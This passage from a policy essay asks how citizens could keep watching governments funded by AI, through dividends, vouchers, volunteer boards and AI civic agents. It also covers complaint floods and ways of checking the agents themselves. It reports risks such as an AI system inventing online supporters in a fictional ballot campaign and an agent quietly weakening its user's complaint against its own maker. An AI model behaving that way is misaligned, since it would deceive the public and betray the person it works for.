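A token tax would replace the state's lost income more easily than it would replace citizens' motive to watch the government. Irwin and colleagues share Drago and Laine's worry about governments that depend on AI taxes, though they overstate the parallel with oil by writing that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Customers would barely notice a tax included in the price, much as Ugandans barely noticed VAT. The law could require companies to show the tax on the bill, but someone who spent $20 a month on AI would then see that $24 a year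 went to the government, which is a weak reason to check how the government spends its money.

A government could also make people's taxes visible by paying them more and openly taking some back. The simulated tax in Indonesia did this, but it increased interest in the budget by only a few points. People who had never earned the money might see the tax as bookkeeping, and they couldn't refuse to pay it if the state deducted it before sending the rest.

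Shareholders have a stronger claim than people who only receive payments, but small shareholders rarely watch their companies. Individual American investors vote only about 30 percent of the shares they own. In the early 1990s, some six million Czechs exchanged cheap vouchers for shares in state companies. Most put their vouchers into investment funds, and some fund managers stripped companies of their assets before the new owners noticed. A 2025 American law gives children born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 each to invest in shares. The money may help them save, but the Czech experience gives little reason to expect them to monitor the companies they invest in.

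People would probably guard a dividend from a public AI fund, as Alaskans guard theirs, but they might not guard much else. Suppose a fund pays 250 million people $10,000 a year. Cutting the dividend by a tenth would cost each of them $1,000, while a supplier that overcharged the state by $5 billion would cost each of them $20. In Matějka and Tabellini's model, attention depends on the square of the stake, so the contract would get as much attention as the cut only if information about it took 2,500 times less effort to get.

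The fund could narrow this gap by paying out whatever is left after public spending, so that every wasteful contract made the next payment smaller. But a useful hospital would also reduce the payment, and voters might come to oppose both. A yearly statement listing each person's share of the revenue and of the main items of spending would avoid a direct trade-off between the dividend and services. It would cost little and might make people feel that the money was theirs, though a similar exercise in Uganda's national survey led hardly anyone to act.

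Vouchers could give people back some of the bargaining power that taxpayers have. Since 2017 Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers that they can give to candidates for city office. Fewer than one in ten residents used them in the early elections. A country could offer similar vouchers for newsrooms, claimants' groups and other watchdogs, which would lose money if they stopped being useful. If 8 percent of 40 million adults gave $100 each, the watchdogs would receive $320 million a year, so the scheme could work even if most people ignored it. Some people would surely give their vouchers to outlets that flattered their own party.

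### Civic roles as a source of standing

If jobs no longer gave people status and company, they might look for both in other activities, such as overseeing institutions. This is the only motive considered here that AI abundance might strengthen.

Recognition can motivate people surprisingly well. Jana Gallus gave symbolic awards to randomly chosen newcomers on the German-language Wikipedia, and 20 percent more of them were still contributing the next month than in the group without awards. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and Kelsey Jack asked hairdressers to sell condoms as part of a public health campaign. Hairdressers who earned stars on a chart in their shop sold about twice as many as those who got a financial reward or no reward. However, the financial rewards were small, and both experiments involved work that was easy to count. Oversight is harder to recognize this way, because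 someone who checks an agency for a year and finds that it works well has done valuable work but may have no results to count.

Some unpaid roles do involve checking. Every prison in England and Wales has an independent monitoring board of local volunteers, who can go almost anywhere in the prison and speak to prisoners in private. Unpaid magistrates decide a large share of criminal cases in both countries. These people have training, colleagues, a regular timetable and a title, which is close to what Jahoda thought a job provided. Older people are overrepresented among them, as one would expect of roles that require free weekdays.

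A benefits agency could have a similar board, with the right to open any file and question the director. Training and supporting 1,000 members at $5,000 each would cost $5 million a year. If each member checked 50 files a year, about 100 of the 50,000 claims they looked at would be wrong refusals. They would miss many of those, but they would also talk to one another.

Social standing has limits as an incentive for oversight. An honour is worth less the more people have it, so a country can't give everyone standing by appointing them all to boards. Members who enjoy the title may avoid upsetting the officials who reappoint them, which is a reason to choose members by lot and limit their terms. Others may chase dramatic discoveries because routine checks bring no credit. Prison boards can report what they find but can't order a governor to change anything, and volunteers whose reports change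 nothing for several years have good reason to quit.

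## Can AI do the watching for citizens?

Pay, fines, rewards and honours are meant to make people put more effort into oversight. AI could instead reduce the effort oversight takes. In March 2026 the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall described one version in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. Everyone would have an AI delegate that follows council and school board meetings, points out decisions that affect its user, files comments on proposed rules and suggests how to vote.

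### How a civic agent would work

Suppose a woman who receives a disability benefit sets up such an agent and tells it what she cares about. The agent reads budgets, court rulings and the benefits agency's decision logs, compares each item with her interests, and discards nearly all of them. When something matters, it sends her a short warning with the evidence and a draft complaint or a recommendation on how to vote. She decides whether to act. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a possible further step, in which the agent votes on her behalf and consults her only when her past choices don't make her view clear.

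Such an agent would do most of the work of finding and reading documents. If reading an overpriced contract takes 42 hours and reading a warning about it takes one minute, the agent cuts the effort by a factor of about 2,500. In Matějka and Tabellini's model, citizens would then give a $20 loss as much attention as they would give a $1,000 loss without the agent.

An AI agent doesn't raise one person's small chance of changing the outcome of a vote. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, even a minute costs 33 cents, far more than a better-informed vote is worth to them personally. An agent therefore helps people who already care a little about public affairs much more than people who don't care at all.

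An agent also can't read what the agency keeps secret, so without the decision logs, the woman's agent sees only her own refusal letter. It would see more if claimants let their agents pool cases. If 5 percent did, the pool would contain about 100 of the 2,000 wrong refusals. A program could then quickly check whether claims with handwritten letters failed more often, and nobody would have to spend months looking for other victims.

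### Tools already in use

Members of Brazil's Congress submit more than 20,000 expense claims a month. In 2016 a group of activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, which turned the expense rules into a program called Rosie that looks for problems such as overpriced meals or purchases that would put a politician in two places at once. Rosie posts suspicious claims on Twitter for the public to confirm or dismiss. The World Bank's *Rosie the Robot*, written by two of the project's leaders, reports that members spent about 10 percent less on meals after Rosie started. That figure comes from the group's own research, and spending might have fallen anyway. Meals are also a tiny part of public spending. The project's documentation on Mintlify says the team runs the analysis by hand about once a month, so the monitoring still depends on volunteers continuing to take part.

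Digital Democracy, a more ambitious system in California, records every word in the state legislature's public hearings, every vote and every political donation. The newsroom CalMatters built it with California Polytechnic State University. AI looks for unusual patterns, such as a legislator who breaks with their voting history or a bill whose text changes completely at the last minute, and journalists decide which ones to investigate. One early story showed that legislators often kill bills by not voting, which lets them avoid blame. Some legislators then called for change, according to CalMatters (2024).

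In January 2026 CalMatters added My Legislator, a weekly email about the subscriber's own two state legislators. Newspack's *How CalMatters drove subscriber and donation growth with their new newsletter* reports that it had 9,000 subscribers within two months, about half of whom took no other CalMatters newsletter. Several subscribers forwarded it to their representatives with questions about their votes. The Online News Association's *My Legislator* later reported more than 10,000 subscribers, or roughly 170 for each of the 120 legislators. That audience is very small but may be enough to matter, since Myers found that state legislators missed fewer votes where the press covered them better, even though most voters there couldn't name them.

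Volunteers are making such tools cheaper to build. ChiHackNight's *Govbot* publishes the activity of every American legislature as free data, updated daily. People have used it to list upcoming hearings and explain local ballots.

### Better-informed citizens or swamped offices

In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page thinks AI could shift power towards citizens. People could have AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. Politicians who expected this would have a reason to make fewer dubious claims. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false.

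However, an ordinary internet search produced about the same gains, and better answers alone probably won't make people ask more questions. An agent that sends warnings without being asked might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) worries about too much participation of the wrong sort in ballot initiatives, in which citizens propose a law and vote on it. Gathering signatures used to take years of work by people who had to persuade one another. In his fictional example, set in 2029, an AI system drafts a harsh immigration law, collects the signatures within days and fills online forums with invented supporters. The law passes with 58 percent of the vote. Altman proposes labels for AI-made content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms.

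Complaints and public comments already show a milder version of the problem. In November 2026, a caseworker for a British member of parliament said AI had written about half the emails her office received, according to BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, which summarizes a report in The Guardian. Some complaints to councils ran to 200 pages. London's transport authority received a record 4,769 information requests in a year, but this was only 5 percent above the previous peak, according to *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Longer messages may therefore be a bigger burden than extra ones. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) found that in almost all reported cases, people used AI to write the text but submitted it themselves. Agents that also submit complaints could greatly increase the volume.

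The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). In *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (2026), McKenna used an AI model to help compare 3.8 million published complaints with one another. Three in five of those from 2025 matched another word for word, which suggests that people were copying templates, so AI doesn't deserve all the blame for the increase.

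A flood of complaints can lead an office to add barriers that also stop genuine ones. In February 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began warning people not to complain about a credit report unless they had already disputed it with the company that produced it. The National Consumer Law Center, an American consumer group, objects in *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) that people must also agree to legally dubious statements before they can complain.

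Even honest complaints could overwhelm the benefits agency. If it refuses 100,000 claims a year, an agent appeals every refusal, and staff spend half an hour on each appeal, the work would take 50,000 hours. That would occupy about 30 people full time, which is most of the agency's human staff. One joint complaint with 100 matching cases would take far less time to read and would be better evidence. American rule-making already works on a similar principle. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) explains that the law requires agencies to consider the arguments in public comments, not how many comments they get.

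Institutions can also use AI to answer citizens' complaints. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that unless agencies' incentives change, AI may give them better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. Someone whose claim is refused might then receive ten polished pages explaining why the agency was right. AI makes it easier for citizens to complain, but officials still need a reason to fear ignoring complaints.

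### Setting the aims and acting on the warnings

Someone has to tell an agent what matters, and people may not know. In spring 2026, about 30 Stanford students trained agents to vote for them on shareholder proposals. The agents matched the students' own earlier votes 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, according to Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*. Two agents matched all ten votes after their students pushed them to ask hard questions or argue back. The agents ran on a small model, so a better model might have matched more votes. But *Training AI to Govern for Us* also reports that the students were often unsure what they thought, and sometimes felt that the AI was doing their thinking for them. Hall, a co-author, later wrote on Free Systems that nobody yet knows whether average people would want to train such an agent, let alone retrain it regularly.

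People may not correct their agents either. On the public website Habermolt, AI agents debate questions on behalf of their users, who get a weekly email inviting them to review something their agent did. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found in *Habermolt* that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion their agent had submitted. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote. But when agents wrote opinions without first interviewing users on the topic, the opinions were noticeably more alike, and in one debate 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. The AI's habits seem to have replaced some of what users would have said.

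False warnings would make people less careful, much as harmless requests make professional reviewers less careful. If an agent checks 1,000 items a month and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, its user gets 120 false warnings a year. If only one real problem turns up that year, the user will probably have stopped reading the warnings before it does.

The *Rewiring Democracy* excerpt raises a deeper worry, that people form political views by discussing them and could lose the ability if agents did it for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined a discussion with AI agents, and by 13.9 points when an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. Delegation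 therefore seems to reduce learning slightly, at least in a short, paid study where everyone had to think about the question first. A user whose agent worked unprompted for years might learn much less. Participants also rated taking part higher than being represented, at 7.6 out of 10 against 6.9.

This matters most for people who watch the government now and might stop. Most people hardly follow their benefits agency, so an AI agent that brought them one useful warning a year would be an improvement.

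### Dependence on a few suppliers

Millions of citizens could end up using agents from the same few companies. In Hall's example, someone asks an agent to file a complaint against the company that built it. The company might prefer a weak complaint or none, and it can change how the agent behaves at any time.

AI models can share errors without anyone intending it. Hall's group found that models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models had access to plenty of the party's website but little from established newspapers. The choice of model can also affect how much influence people have. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 moved the group's budget closer to their users' wishes than agents using four rival models did. Agents also had more influence when their users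 told them to write longer messages or cooperate less.

The claimant is worst off if her agent and the benefits agency use the same model. Her agent could then misread the doctor's handwriting as the agency did and assure her that the refusal was correct.

Citizens could instead control the models, code and data behind their agents, as *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) recommends. Few people would want to run their own system, but a claimants' group could run one for its members. This would also protect privacy, since an agent has to store the political views it represents, and a government could use those records to find its critics. Page points out that East Germany's secret police needed one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants, while AI could let a government monitor everyone far more cheaply.

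### Who checks the checker?

When an AI agent reports no problems, there may be none, or the agent may have missed them. A second agent can check the first, but its report raises the same doubt. People can end this chain of checks by comparing a small part of the work with the original evidence themselves.

| Check on the agents | What people still have to do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Competing agents | Judge the cases where agents disagree | Errors that all the agents share |
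| Public audits with planted faults | Invent the faults and publish how many each agent finds | Kinds of fault that nobody has imagined |
| Random samples | Reread a few hundred original files | Very rare errors |

Competition works well only if the agents differ. Suppose each of three agents misses a fault 20 percent of the time. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss it less than 1 percent of the time. If a shared blind spot accounts for 15 of those 20 percentage points, all three miss it at least 15 percent of the time. Changing supplier may not help, since the agents that Habermolt's users brought from elsewhere wrote opinions just as similar as those the site's own agents wrote. It would be better to give a claimants' group and a taxpayers' group their own agents, running on different models, and have people decide the cases on which the agents disagree.

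People can expose a large error with a small test. In July 2026, Marcum and Haddad showed that anyone could inflate the comment counts displayed on the US government's rule-making website by claiming that one submission represented up to 999,999 people. Their test raised one count from 310 to over a million. News outlets had reported 500,000 comments on another proposal that had actually received about 164,000. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) reports that in September the government removed the form question that allowed this, though Marcum and Haddad don't know whether their test was the reason.

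People could check the benefits agency with little work by reading a random sample of its refusals. Of 300 chosen from the year's 100,000, about six would be wrong. If the claimants' agents had passed them all as correct, a person who spent half an hour on each file would need 150 hours, or about a month of full-time work, to discover that both the agency and the agents were failing. The sample wouldn't need to grow even if millions more people used the agents. But the person would have to read the original letters, since summaries by the same AI could repeat the mistake, and would need to know the benefit rules well enough to recognize a wrong refusal that every AI involved had passed as correct.
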